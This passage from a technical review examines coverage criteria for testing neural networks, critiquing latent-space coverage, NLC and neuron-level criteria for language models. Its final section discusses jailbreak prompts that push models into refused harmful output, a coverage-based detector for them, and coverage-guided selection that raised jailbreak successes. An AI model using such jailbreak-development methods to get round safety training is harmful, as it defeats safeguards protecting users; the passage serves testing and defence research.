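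Dola and colleagues' main experiments combine three dimensions at a time, with each dimension divided into 20 sections. A VAE with eight useful dimensions then has at most 448,000 cells, and each image fills 56 of them, one for each combination of three dimensions. Ten thousand images could in principle fill every cell, because each combination has only 20³ = 8,000. If each cell instead combined all the dimensions, there would be far too many to fill, around 10⁸¹ by their count for several of their data sets. If t, the number of dimensions combined, is small, a criterion can use combinations without making natural inputs sparse.

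The criterion does respond to variety. Dola and colleagues added either images with a new feature, such as a new shape or size, or about nine times as many images without one. The images with new features raised coverage more in 585 of 750 comparisons. New rotations made no significant difference, probably because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

Dola and colleagues also report correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of errors a suite reveals, and Kim, Humbatova and colleagues repeat in their 2026 review of NLC that the criterion correlates strongly with fault detection. This result is almost automatic, because the experimenters built each suite by adding images to the previous one, so coverage and the number of errors could only rise. The number of correctly classified images also rose, and would have correlated similarly with coverage. A proper test would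 have compared suites of equal size.

### What the generative model misses

A learned space is only as complete as its training data. *TEASMA* (2023) points out that a VAE's latent space is usable only for inputs from its training distribution. If the training photographs contain no overturned lorries, the detector may discard a photograph of one as unrealistic, and no empty cell will show the tester that such photographs are missing. Removing the detector doesn't help, because the VAE assigns every input, even pure noise, to some cell.

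The number of images accepted also depends on the detector. Dola and colleagues gave three detectors the same 2,000 generated images, and the detectors accepted 1,628, 1,686 and 1,845 of them. The most accurate kind of detector, according to the research they cite, took more than two hours to check 10,000 MNIST images.

A VAE also discards detail. For ImageNet, Dola and colleagues reduced the images to 32 × 32 pixels for the VAE, while the networks under test used 224 × 224. The smaller images have about 2% as many pixels, so a fine adversarial pattern would mostly average out, and the original and attacked images would probably fall in the same cells.

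Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) later used combinations in the latent space to generate rare inputs, and report that these target rare errors more effectively than existing methods. This helps with unusual inputs that are within the range of what the VAE has learned, but it can't supply a feature that the VAE never encountered.

### Using cells to choose which inputs to label

Li and colleagues' alternative, in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, aims instead to estimate how accurate a network will be in a particular setting when labels are expensive. In their example, a hospital may have thousands of scans but need a biopsy to label each one. If it labels n randomly chosen scans, the variance of its estimate is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true accuracy. With 80% accuracy and 100 labels, the standard deviation is 4 percentage points.

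The hospital can do better if it knows something about each scan that is related to errors. Let H be 1 if the network is right about a scan and 0 if it is wrong, and let Z be the known feature. The law of total variance is

Var(H) = E[Var(H | Z)] + Var(E[H | Z])

The first term is the average variance among scans with the same Z, and the second is the variance between groups with different Z. Suppose half the scans are sharp and the network gets all of them right, while the other half are blurred and it gets 60% right. Overall accuracy is 80% and the total variance is 0.16. The variance is 0 among the sharp scans and 0.24 among the blurred ones, so the first term is 0.12 and the second is 0.04. If the hospital labels equal numbers of sharp and blurred scans, the second term no longer adds to the variance of the estimate, and the hospital needs 75 labels to get the precision that 100 random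 ones would give.

An obvious choice for Z is the network's confidence in its answer. Li and colleagues divided the inputs into three groups by confidence and took more samples from the less confident ones. On three MNIST networks, the variance was between 20% and 38% of what random sampling gave. But when they trained a network on data with two digits' labels swapped, the variance was about three to four times as large as with random sampling. Confidence is least reliable when the network doesn't suit the data, which is when the hospital most needs the test.

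They therefore used the last hidden layer instead, with 20 sections per neuron. The sample should fill these sections in the same proportions as the full set of unlabelled data. To measure the match, they average the cross-entropy over the neurons. For one neuron it is

−Σ (share of all data in a section) × log(share of the sample in that section)

which is smallest when the two sets of shares are equal. For example, if 80% of the data fall in one section and 20% in another, an 80/20 sample scores 0.50 and a 50/50 sample scores 0.69. A coverage criterion would give both samples 100%, because both reach both sections.

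The algorithm starts with 30 random inputs. It then draws 300 random groups of five, adds the group that gives the lowest cross-entropy, and repeats until the sample is large enough. The inputs are labeled only after the sample is complete, and the estimate is the share that the network got right.

Li and colleagues ran 20 experiments with digits, road images and ImageNet photographs, mostly with samples of 35 to 180. The variance of their accuracy estimates was 37.5% to 70.8% of that of random sampling, and 51% on average. Their method therefore needed about half as many labels for the same variance, because the variance of random sampling is inversely proportional to the number of labels. The saving was smallest for LeNet-5, which was already 98.7% accurate. The algorithm matches neurons one at a time, so the sample may still have the wrong mix of joint cells and give a biased estimate.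 The variance figures include any such bias, because Li and colleagues measured the squared distance from the true accuracy.

The critics' own method thus depends on discretising neuron outputs, as KMNC does, but it weights each section by how often outputs on real data fall in it. The critics also tried dividing inputs by surprise, as they had with confidence, and found this ineffective.

This method estimates average accuracy on the inputs the hospital collected. An attacker's inputs aren't among them, so the method isn't a defence against adversarial examples either.

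### When training and test data share a bias

A comparison with real data depends on where the data came from. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) raise this objection to neuron coverage in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*. High coverage implies that the tests exercise many of the features the network learned in training, but that might only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases. If every photo in both sets was taken in daylight, the tests can activate every neuron without showing how the network performs on photos taken at night.

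More data from the same source won't fix this. Suppose a network classifies 80% of all relevant images correctly, but those images are twice as likely to be in the test set as the ones it gets wrong, perhaps because clear photographs are easier to find online. Its measured accuracy will then be about 89%, however large the test set is.

The objection applies to SDCC when both data sets come from the same collection, since a low value may then mean only that they share the same gaps. It also applies to latent-space coverage, because the VAE learns from the training data. It applies less to Li and colleagues' method, because that method uses data from where the network will be used. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that all the X-rays taken at one hospital in a year can serve as a random sample for that hospital, if its X-rays change little from year to year. Extending the result to other hospitals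 also requires assuming that their X-rays are similar.

SDCC can expose a bias if a tester compares the training data with data from actual use. Night photographs would appear as new combinations, but only if one of the factors records lighting. In Cody and colleagues' initial experiments without the region factor, the remaining factors barely detected rotation, even when every digit lay on its side.

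## Coverage measured without cells

KMNC, surprise coverage and latent-space coverage all divide a quantity into ranges and count the ranges that the tests reach. If this discretisation is what makes coverage misleading, a criterion that uses neuron outputs directly should do better. Yuan and colleagues (2023) proposed such a criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*.

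They designed it to meet eight requirements, which Humbatova and colleagues set out in their 2026 critique. A criterion should measure each neuron's continuous output, the correlations between neurons, the shape of a layer's outputs, and their density. It should also run as matrix arithmetic on standard hardware, update with little computation as new tests arrive, need no settings such as NC's threshold or KMNC's k, and be able to use information from the training data. Yuan and colleagues found that no earlier criterion met all eight.

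### Variance and covariance instead of sections

NLC measures how widely a test suite spreads the outputs of each neuron. If a neuron's mean output over n tests is μ, its variance is

σ² = (1/n) · Σ (output − μ)²

Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 have a mean of 0 and a variance of 100. For two neurons i and j, the covariance is

cov(i, j) = mean of (output of i − μᵢ) × (output of j − μⱼ)

It is positive if the two outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. For a layer of m neurons, NLC averages the sizes of all m² covariances, ignoring their signs:

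NLC of a layer = (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

The score for the network is the sum over its layers.

This formula has an odd consequence. Suppose a layer has two neurons and a suite has two tests, with outputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1). We then add two tests, with outputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

| Suite | Variance of each neuron | Covariance | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tests | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four tests | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

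The smaller suite produces only half of the combinations of high and low outputs and the larger one produces all of them, but NLC falls from 1 to 0.5. Two-way coverage, which treats each neuron as on or off, would rise from 50% to 100%. NLC is higher when neurons move together, even though the suite then explores less of what the layer can do.

Humbatova and colleagues object that the formula counts each covariance between two different neurons twice and loses the pattern of the correlations. In their example, three neurons each have a variance of 4, and NLC is 16/9 for two different patterns. In one, the first and second neurons have a covariance of 1, as do the second and third. In the other, only the first and third neurons have a nonzero covariance, which is 2.

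Humbatova and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the table of covariances, which measures the volume that the outputs spread over. It is 56 in the first case and 48 in the second. In the two-neuron example it rises from 0 to 1, as it should. But the determinant is always 0 if any neuron gives the same output on every test, or if the suite has no more tests than the layer has neurons. It therefore could not rank suites of 500 tests on a layer of 512 neurons. They acknowledge that it takes longer to compute and leaves NLC's other problems unsolved.

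### A new test can lower the score

Under criteria such as KMNC, adding a test never lowers the score. This property is called monotonicity, and NLC lacks it. In Humbatova and colleagues' example, a suite gives a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, with a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5. The larger suite is no less thorough, and the new tests may be important boundary cases.

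This happens often. If a suite of n tests has mean μ and variance σ², one more test with output x changes the variance to

n/(n + 1) · σ² + n/(n + 1)² · (x − μ)²

which is lower than σ² whenever

|x − μ| < σ · √((n + 1)/n)

In a large suite, any test within about one standard deviation of the mean lowers a neuron's variance. If the outputs follow a bell curve, that is about 68% of tests. (In language models, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, found that adding adversarial text lowered NLC, though they print this condition with the fraction upside down.)

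As a repair, Yuan and colleagues proposed ignoring any test that does not raise the score. The score then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the rule ignores +5 and −5, and the final score is 100. If +5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25, the rule keeps all four tests, and the final score is 62.5. The running score never falls, but the full suite in this order still scores less than +10 and −10 alone.

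Humbatova and colleagues tested how much order matters by computing NLC on standard test images, shuffled 20 times for each of three networks. The lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. These gaps are worst cases; for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, where the gap was 4.22%, the standard deviation was only about 1% of the mean. A tester could fix the order in advance and always get the same score, but a difference of a few percent between two suites might still come from the chosen order.

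The repair also changes what NLC measures. For a single neuron, the subset of a test suite with the highest variance contains only the tests with the lowest and highest outputs. A rule that accepts only increases in variance favours these extremes and ignores a wider range of middle outputs as the variance grows. This makes the repaired score resemble NBC and SNAC, which also reward extreme outputs.

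### Ranking suites by their diversity

Scores from different criteria are on different scales, so an NLC of 0.7 can't be compared directly with an NC of 0.5. Yuan and colleagues instead built suites, decided which should score higher, and checked whether each criterion agreed. For images, the first comparison used three suites:

| Suite | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Real images | 10,000 |
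| ×10 | Copies of 100 of those images with random noise | 100,000 |
| ×1 | Copies made in the same way | 10,000 |

They expected the real images to score highest and the ×1 suite lowest. They report that NLC tracked diversity in both images and text, for generative networks as well as classifiers. But when Ren and colleagues later built similar suites for language models, NLC gave the expected order in only one of five comparisons, while KMNC did so in 14 of 15.

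Humbatova and colleagues object to the expected order because diversity depends on how one measures it. Two images that look almost identical to a person can produce very different neuron outputs, as happens with adversarial examples. A diverse suite may also have low coverage if it consists mostly of unusual cases.

They tested the expected order on CIFAR-10 by comparing histograms of neuron activity, using a divergence that is 0 for identical histograms. Noisy suites made from 100 random images diverged from the full test set by 0.00006 on average. Suites made from 100 images in a single cluster of similar activity diverged by 0.011 on average, almost 200 times as much. They conclude that noisy copies of a few images are not necessarily less diverse than the original set.

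This measure captures diversity poorly, though. A histogram of the heights of 100 random people looks much like that of a whole city, but the city still has far more different people. A tester looking for unknown errors has good reason to prefer 10,000 real photographs to noisy copies of just 100. The expected order is a sensible way to rank the suites by usefulness, even if the idea of coverage doesn't require it.

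NLC's own formula gives little reason to expect that ranking. On average, a neuron's variance over a random sample of n images is (n − 1)/n of its variance over the full set, so 100 random images keep about 99% of it. The covariances don't favor the larger set either, because chance correlations tend to inflate them in small samples. The repaired score is more likely to produce the expected ranking, because a larger and more varied suite contains more extreme outputs to keep. NLC's success in Yuan and colleagues' comparison may therefore depend partly on the same rule that makes it sensitive to order.

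### Adversarial examples and perturbed images that cause no error

For their second set of comparisons, which concerned errors, Yuan and colleagues made one suite of successful PGD examples and another of successful C&W examples, and expected both to score higher than the ordinary test images. Both also score higher under many criteria that use cells, so this result does little to distinguish NLC from those criteria.

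In a more demanding comparison, Yuan and colleagues perturbed 1,000 random test images with the same attacks, but without changing the network's answers. They expected this suite to score above zero but below the 10,000 ordinary images, because it was a tenth of the size and caused no new errors. Of all the criteria compared, including those that count cells, only NLC gave the expected order. They concluded that the other criteria respond to how much a perturbation changes an image rather than to errors.

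This agrees with Chen and colleagues' results for SNAC. But isolating the effect of an error would require comparing equal numbers of adversarial examples and harmless perturbations, rather than 1,000 perturbed images with 10,000 ordinary ones.

Humbatova and colleagues question the expected order. A perturbation that leaves the network's answer unchanged can still move an image closer to the decision boundary, where a later version of the network might get it wrong. They tested this with 101 mutants, which are networks seeded with artificial versions of developers' mistakes. A suite "kills" a mutant if it reveals the seeded fault. The ordinary CIFAR-10 test images killed 44 mutants, and perturbed versions with unchanged answers killed 46.

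The difference of two mutants is too small to show that the perturbed images are better tests, though it does show that they needn't be worse. But Humbatova and colleagues apparently perturbed the whole test set, whereas Yuan and colleagues perturbed only a tenth, so the counterexample removes one of the reasons for expecting a lower score.

Their more basic objection is that a suite can reveal many faults and still deserve a low coverage score. If that is right, giving the PGD suite a high score counts no more in favor of NLC than it does in favor of SNAC.

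NLC can also miss an adversarial example entirely. The two-neuron network described earlier passed five tests, from (0.6, 0.5) to (4.6, 4.5), but failed on the nearby input (1.55, 1.60). For its layer of two neurons, the scores are:

| Suite | NLC |
|---|---|
| Five passing tests | 2.00 |
| Five passing tests and (1.55, 1.60), which fails | 1.80 |
| Five passing tests and (5, 4.9), which passes | 2.47 |

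The repaired rule would discard the only test that exposes the error, because that test's output lies near the middle of the existing outputs and so adds no spread. It would keep the other test, which exposes no error.

A small change to an image can have a much larger effect on a deep network's later layers, so an adversarial example won't always lower NLC. But its outputs can still be ordinary. If an attack makes a network classify a 3 as an 8 with high confidence, the class scores may be much like those of a real 8, and the suite probably already contains many real 8s.

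### A score without a maximum

NLC has no upper limit, because variances can be arbitrarily large. A tester therefore can't convert the score into a percentage or use it to decide when to stop. Yuan and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that coverage for neural networks isn't directly comparable to code coverage, and that developers should just try to make NLC as high as possible.

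Humbatova and colleagues answer that this gives developers no stopping point. They concede that 100% coverage is often impractical even for ordinary programs, because no test can reach some targets, but a developer can still set a realistic goal. They also accept that NLC may be useful for guiding test generators, since a search only has to compare the scores of two inputs. Yuan and colleagues used it this way and report that searches guided by NLC exposed higher-quality and more varied errors. Humbatova and colleagues call this part of the study properly designed, though they note that the lack of monotonicity affects searches too.

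The lack of a maximum also makes it hard to combine layers. Layers with larger outputs have larger variances and count for more in the sum. In Humbatova and colleagues' experiments, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total for every network and data set. This weight comes from the scale of the outputs, not from a judgement about the layer's importance. Testers might still want to give later layers extra weight, because they tend to represent more abstract features.

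That scale can be arbitrary. Doubling every weight and bias in a classifier's final layer quadruples that layer's NLC without changing the classifier's answers. KMNC stays the same because each neuron's training range doubles along with its outputs.

Humbatova and colleagues recommend a separate score for each layer, much as code coverage tools report each file separately. Testers could then focus on the layers that matter to them. The drawback is that one test suite may score higher than another on some layers and lower on others, so neither is better overall.

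### What cells guarantee and what they hide

Cells avoid these problems. A cell stays covered once a test reaches it, so coverage never falls and the order of the tests doesn't matter. The number of cells is finite, so the score has a maximum. Suppose the neuron with outputs of +10 and −10 has a training range from −10 to 10, divided into six equal sections. The two tests give a KMNC of 33%, and adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 raises it to 67%.

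The price is that differences within a cell disappear. If the two new outputs were +6 and −6 instead, KMNC would still be 67%, while the variance would be 68 instead of 62.5. The inventors of surprise coverage accepted the same trade when they divided their continuous score into ranges. (Two of them, Kim and Yoo, are also authors of the critique of NLC.)

Humbatova and colleagues think a continuous criterion might have these guarantees without using cells, perhaps by measuring volume, but they expect it to be hard to compute. Simple examples exist for a single neuron.

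| Measure | +10 and −10 | After adding +5 and −5 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, as in NLC | 100 | 62.5 | Can fall |
| Highest output minus lowest | 20 | 20 | Ignores everything in between |
| Sum of squared distances from the mean | 200 | 250 | Rises when a tester repeats the same tests |
| Share of the training range within 2 of a test's output | 20% | 60% | Depends on the chosen distance |
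| KMNC with six sections | 33% | 67% | Depends on the chosen number of sections |

Apart from the variance, none of these measures can fall when tests are added to a suite, and none depends on the order of the tests. The fourth measure also has a maximum of 100% and uses no cells. However, it requires a chosen distance, which plays much the same role as the width of a section, and Yuan and colleagues wanted to avoid needing such a setting.

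Extending this measure to a whole layer makes coverage sparse again. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, each with its training range scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a test covers every combination in which each neuron's output is within 0.1 of its output on that test. One test then covers at most 0.2¹⁰⁰ of the space, or about 10⁻⁷⁰, and 10,000 tests cover at most about 10⁻⁶⁶. A tester could instead measure each neuron separately, as KMNC does, and reach full coverage with a few well-chosen tests, but would again learn little about how the neurons behave in combination.

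A covered neighbourhood, like a cell, can still contain adversarial examples. Whether it does depends on whether the network's margin at the test is large enough for the distance covered. Removing the cells changes how a criterion scores a suite, but one passed test still isn't reliable evidence about the inputs around it.

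## Language models

Most of the networks in the experiments so far work on images, which an attacker can change by a barely visible amount at every pixel. Text can't be changed so finely, because even the smallest edit changes a character or a word. Language models also produce a separate set of neuron outputs for every word, so researchers had to decide what to count before they could measure coverage.

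### What counts as a neuron

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these lists through a stack of blocks. The first part of each block, called attention, lets a token take in information from other tokens:

new information = Σ wᵢ · vᵢ, with weights w = softmax(q · kᵢ / √d)

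The token supplies q, every token i supplies kᵢ and vᵢ, and d is the number of entries in q. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so a token whose k matches q well contributes more. Several of these computations, called heads, run in parallel. The second part of the block, called the feed-forward part, passes each token separately through two ordinary layers of neurons.

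Ren and colleagues count four sets of numbers in each block as neurons: the combined outputs of the heads, the weighted sums computed from them, and the outputs of both feed-forward layers. They leave out q, k and v, which they treat as intermediate steps. This gives about 745,000 neurons across the 32 blocks of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

Each neuron has one output per token, but the criteria need one number per text, so Ren and colleagues average over the tokens. Averaging can hide the effect of a small edit. Suppose a neuron's average ranges from 0 to 2 in training, and its output is 1 on all 20 tokens of a sentence. If an edit raises one of these outputs to 11, the average rises only to 1.5, still inside the training range. In a 200-token text, it would rise only to 1.05.

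*LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds the threshold on any token of the model's answer. (A different Xie led the work on DeepHunter.) This avoids the dilution, but longer answers tend to cover more neurons. If a neuron has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold on each token, a 100-token answer has a 63% chance of covering it. In the paper's experiments on LLaMA-2, 1,000 prompts based on one category of question covered 91% of neurons, leaving only 9% for other categories to add.

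### Adversarial text against harmless edits

Most of the image studies did not compare adversarial examples with an equal number of harmless perturbations. Ren and colleagues made this comparison on models with 12 million to 7 billion parameters. They tested three encoders, which read a whole text at once (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT), two decoders, which generate text from left to right (GPT-2 and LLaMA-2), and T5, which combines both designs. The classification tasks were sorting news, judging reviews, matching questions and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

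The study covers seven criteria: NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC, NLC, the repaired NLC, which ignores tests that lower the score, and causality-aware coverage (CC). CC is the share of connections between neurons that a statistical test can recover from the neurons' outputs on the test suite.

Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly, with equal numbers from each class. They added either 5,000 adversarial versions or 5,000 versions with similar edits that left the model's answer unchanged. In their example, the model's answer to a question changed when "medicine" was misspelled but not when "How" was.

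Three adversarial attacks raised LLaMA-2's NBC from 45.0% to 61.6%, 65.5% and 67.5%, but harmless edits raised it almost as much. The table gives the average changes for the decoders in percentage points (hundredths for NLC, which has no maximum). The last column gives the number of model types, out of three, for which adversarial text raised the score significantly more than harmless edits did.

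| Criterion | Harmless edits | Adversarial edits | Significant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 3 of 3 |
| KMNC, k = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3 of 3 |
| NBC | 21.6 | 22.1 | 2 of 3 |
| SNAC | 21.8 | 22.6 | 3 of 3 |
| CC | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3 of 3 |
| NLC | −1.9 | −1.3 | 0 of 3 |
| Repaired NLC | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0 of 3 |

The study also tested lower thresholds for NC and smaller values of k for KMNC. At those settings, the scores were often close to their maximum before any text was added, and most differences were zero or not significant.

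Ren and colleagues report that coverage rose by a total of 2.849 for adversarial text and 2.757 for harmless text over 33 combinations of criterion, setting and model type. That is a difference of 0.28 percentage points per combination, although their abstract gives 0.32. The entries in their results table add up to 1.596 and 1.520, a difference of 0.23 points per combination. The discrepancy hardly matters because the extra effect of an error is tiny on any of these figures. By the table's totals, harmless edits raised coverage 95% as much as adversarial ones.

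The average hides a promising result for CC. This criterion started at only about 2%, so a rise of 0.6 points is large, and on the decoders the rise was six times that from harmless edits. For the other criteria, the difference is probably real but too small for a tester to judge from it whether a suite contains errors. Some of that difference may also come from the amount of editing, since an attack keeps changing a text until the answer changes.

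The starting scores help explain why almost any new text raises NBC and SNAC. Suppose a neuron's training range comes from N texts, and a suite has n texts from the same source. The chance that the highest output of all comes from the suite, and so lies above the training range, is

n / (N + n)

With 5,000 tests, the starting NBC scores of 45.0% to 49.7% imply that the ranges were based on only about 5,000 to 6,000 texts, although the smallest training set for these tasks had 25,000. Outputs outside such narrow ranges are not unusual. If the ranges came from 5,000 texts, adding another 5,000 ordinary texts to the tests would raise the expected score from 50% to 67%, and this 17-point rise is most of the 19 to 22 points that harmless edits added.

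Measuring the activation ranges properly takes a lot of storage. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal states for 8,000 queries, which they estimated to be 0.0002% of the training data. They therefore left out KMNC, NBC and SNAC, which depend on these ranges.

### Variety and guided generation

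Coverage depended much more on the variety of the texts than on whether they caused errors. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 real texts with 5,000 lightly edited copies of a small subset of them. LLaMA-2's neuron boundary coverage (NBC) was 45.0% for the real texts and 26.3% for the copies, a gap of nearly 19 points. The gap between adversarial and harmless edits was half a point.

They also scored a larger set of copies, which they expected to fall between the other two. They report the expected order in 44 of 56 cases, but their tables contain only 55, and in one case marked as a success the larger set of copies scored higher than the real texts (0.481 against 0.479). The correct count is therefore 43 of 55. Seven of the 12 failures involved the two forms of NLC, and four involved NC at low thresholds.

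The criteria also usually gave higher scores to suites with two classes than to equally large suites with one, and the full expected order held in 30 of 33 cases. However, 29 of the 33 printed two-class scores match those of the original suites with all classes to three decimals. Two of the four tasks have more than two classes, so some of these figures may not come from separate suites.

Ren and colleagues generated tests with a fuzzer that edits texts at random and, when an edited text raises coverage, saves it for further editing. Each version of the fuzzer produced 10,000 texts.

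| Guidance | Adversarial examples | Gain over random editing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | – |
| NC | 1,604 | 0.15 points |
| SNAC | 1,801 | 2.12 points |
| NBC | 1,815 | 2.26 points |
| All three | 2,045 | 4.56 points |

These results support the 4.56-point gain reported in the paper's abstract, not the 3.35 points in its introduction. A gain of 4.56 points means 29% more adversarial examples. The 0.15-point difference for NC could easily be due to chance. On translation and summarisation, guidance by all three criteria also lowered BLEU, a standard quality score for generated text, by more than random editing did (10.65% compared with 7.11%). The extra computation took about two hours.

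The unguided version apparently edited only the original texts, so the gain, as with DeepHunter, may come simply from saving edited texts for further editing. The order of the results fits this explanation, because NC was often close to its maximum and would have saved few texts, while the combined rule saves a text if any of the three scores rises.

Xie and colleagues included the missing control in their LeCov experiments, a fuzzer that saves prompts at random. They report that fuzzing guided by coverage found more untruthful or toxic answers than several competing methods. But their fuzzer deletes and swaps words at random. Ren and colleagues rejected word swaps because they can change a sentence's meaning, for example by turning "a man with a telescope" into "a telescope with a man". So a model that answers a scrambled question differently hasn't necessarily made an error.

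### Jailbreak prompts

Jailbreak prompts are designed to make a model produce harmful content that its developers trained it to refuse. Zhou and colleagues studied whether coverage differs between ordinary queries and jailbreak prompts. They tested four models, from OPT-125M to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2, and measured neuron outputs at the last token of the query. In models that process text from left to right, only the outputs at this token can depend on the whole query.

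Adding 500 jailbreak prompts to 1,500 ordinary queries raised NC in the attention parts by 15.2% on average, compared with 3.2% for 500 paraphrases. A second test replaced a third of the 1,500 queries instead of adding to them, which rules out suite size as the cause. The table gives the average relative change in NC over the four models.

| Replacement for 500 ordinary queries | Attention | Feed-forward |
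|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of ordinary queries | −4.0% | −3.6% |
| Plain harmful requests | −0.1% | −1.2% |
| Jailbreak prompts | +10.7% | −0.5% |

Jailbreak prompts clearly raised NC in the attention parts but not in the feed-forward parts. Plain harmful requests had almost no effect in either, so harmful content alone doesn't explain the rise. The unusual form of jailbreak prompts is a more likely cause. NC also rose in OPT-125M and Pythia-12B, which have had no safety training and so no trained refusals to overcome. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unusual wording may be the reason in those models. Harmless queries written in an equally unusual form would test this, but the study didn't include any.

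They then trained a small network to recognise jailbreak prompts. Its input is the number of active neurons in the attention part of each block, which is only 12 numbers for OPT-125M. They trained it on 2,500 queries of each kind and tested it on six sets of queries, four of them from sources not used in training. Its average accuracy was 95.2% on OPT-125M, 93.9% on LLaMA-2 and 91.7% on Pythia-12B. The headline figure of 93.61% is the mean of the three.

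The detector's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak prompt ranged from 77% to 100%. It raised false alarms for 4.5% of ordinary questions from an unfamiliar source on OPT-125M and 17.9% on Pythia-12B. Such false alarm rates matter when attacks are rare. If one query in 1,000 is a jailbreak prompt, and a detector catches 97% of jailbreak prompts but wrongly flags 4.4% of ordinary queries, only one in 46 of its flags will be correct.

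None of the test prompts came from an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to evade it. Yan, Tao and colleagues had shown for images that an attack can succeed while barely changing coverage, so the detector's accuracy against such an attacker could be much lower.

The detector also has a different purpose from a coverage criterion. It classifies queries that someone has already written, while a tester checking whether a suite is adequate needs to know what it lacks. Suppose a suite contains ten kinds of jailbreak prompt and the model refuses them all, but an eleventh kind would work. A detector could recognise all ten kinds perfectly without showing that the eleventh is missing.

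Zhou and colleagues also used coverage to choose which jailbreak prompts to develop further. After five rounds, this method had 32 successes and random choice had 12. But the coverage method already led 6 to 2 in the first round, before coverage had influenced any choice, so part of the lead was luck.

### Coverage of harmful requests

Suites for safety testing consist mainly of harmful requests, and adding ordinary prompts to them can raise coverage more than adding jailbreak prompts. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, found this with Vicuna, LLaMA-2 and Qwen-2.5, each with about 7 billion parameters. They averaged the relative rises of five neuron-level criteria: NC, NLC, two top-k measures and one that groups similar neuron outputs. Zhou and colleagues' suite of ordinary queries, by contrast, gained coverage from jailbreak prompts. In both cases, coverage seems to respond more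 to how much new prompts differ from those already in the suite than to whether they are harmful.

Wei and colleagues therefore measure only activity related to harmful requests. They run 100 such requests through the model and use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to extract 64 directions from the model's internal states. The score of a prompt x on direction j is

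fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the model's internal state, μ its average over the 100 requests, and vⱼ the direction. Their six criteria then count cells much as before. One cuts each direction into ten sections, as KMNC does for neurons, and another counts pairs of directions that are active together.

The table compares the average rises after equal numbers of prompts were added, on two collections of harmful requests called SorryBench and ORBench.

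| Added prompts | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench | RACC, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 8.8% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Paraphrases | 7.8% | 21.7% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary prompts | 21.6% | 43.3% | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Successful jailbreak prompts | 9.6% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 17.9% |

Ordinary prompts add little to RACC coverage, which makes RACC useful for removing irrelevant tests. It is less clear whether its coverage reflects the model's failures. The fairest test compares successful jailbreak prompts with the same number of additional harmful requests. On SorryBench the difference was under two percentage points, and for Vicuna it almost disappeared (7.63% against 7.62%).

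RACC also depends on which requests supply its directions. Wei and colleagues found that coverage was 25% lower for test suites from categories of harm absent from those 100 requests than for suites from the categories included in them. They take this as evidence that the criterion measures the intended concepts. But it also means that if a tester overlooks a kind of harm when choosing the requests, testing for that harm later will add little coverage. Latent-space coverage of images has the same weakness when the training photographs lack a feature.

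*Less is Enough* (2026) uses the features found by a sparse autoencoder as another alternative to neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The paper measures the share of task-relevant features that a data set activates, but uses this measure to create varied data, not to judge test suites.

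All the models in these published coverage studies are well behind the leading ones. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and the newest models tested, Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5, are from 2024. The largest has 27 billion parameters. Ren and colleagues found similar trends from 110 million to 7 billion parameters, but this is weak evidence about much larger models that reason at length and use tools. Guo and colleagues list generalisation across tasks and models as an open problem for all coverage-guided testing. Only the developers of the leading closed models, and people they give access to, can measure neuron coverage in those models, because it requires their internal outputs.
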